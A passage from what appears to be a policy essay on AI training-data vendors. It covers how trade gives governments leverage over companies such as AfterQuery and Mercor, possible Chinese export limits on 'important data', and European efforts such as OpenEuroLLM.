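Trade also gives governments leverage over vendors. A government that can end half of AfterQuery's revenue by telling its labs to stop buying could ask for a favour, such as a meeting with the engineers on a rival's project, without having any legal authority over the company. Mercor could refuse the same request and lose little revenue. A ban on sales would remove this leverage, a modest security benefit of a measure aimed at competition. A lab can get some of the same benefit without waiting for a ban by asking each vendor what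 share of its revenue comes from each country and treating any share above, say, a fifth as a jurisdictional tie.

### China's own limits and Europe's alternatives

According to Dagher, Chinese commerce officials have reportedly begun talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of important training data. He takes this as evidence that Beijing considers the data strategic. Roko's Basilisk describes Chinese regulators as already drafting limits, but the talks may end without a rule. The limits, like Dagher's proposal, appear to be motivated by competition.

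China requires a security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad. Since 2024, companies have been able to assume that their data isn't important unless regulators have told them or publicly announced that it is. Regulators could therefore restrict exports of training data by listing it as important, without a new law. A foreign lab whose vendor employs annotators in China would then risk losing access to unfinished work. The lab can prepare by having the vendor send work out of China every day, as far as the current rules allow, and by keeping instructions and graders outside the country.

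European governments are more worried about depending on American technology. Under its Data Union Strategy of November 2025, the European Commission plans "data labs" to help companies pool and prepare data for AI. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres, has about €37 million to build open models in European languages. Both efforts should make more European data available, but neither is mainly meant to produce the expert tasks and graders that labs buy from Surge or Mercor.

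A European lab that wants to avoid American suppliers has to check more than where a vendor is based. An American court might be able to demand Toloka's files if the company used an American cloud host or an American administrator, even if every annotator worked in Europe. Jeff Bezos's investment in Toloka wouldn't by itself give the court that power.
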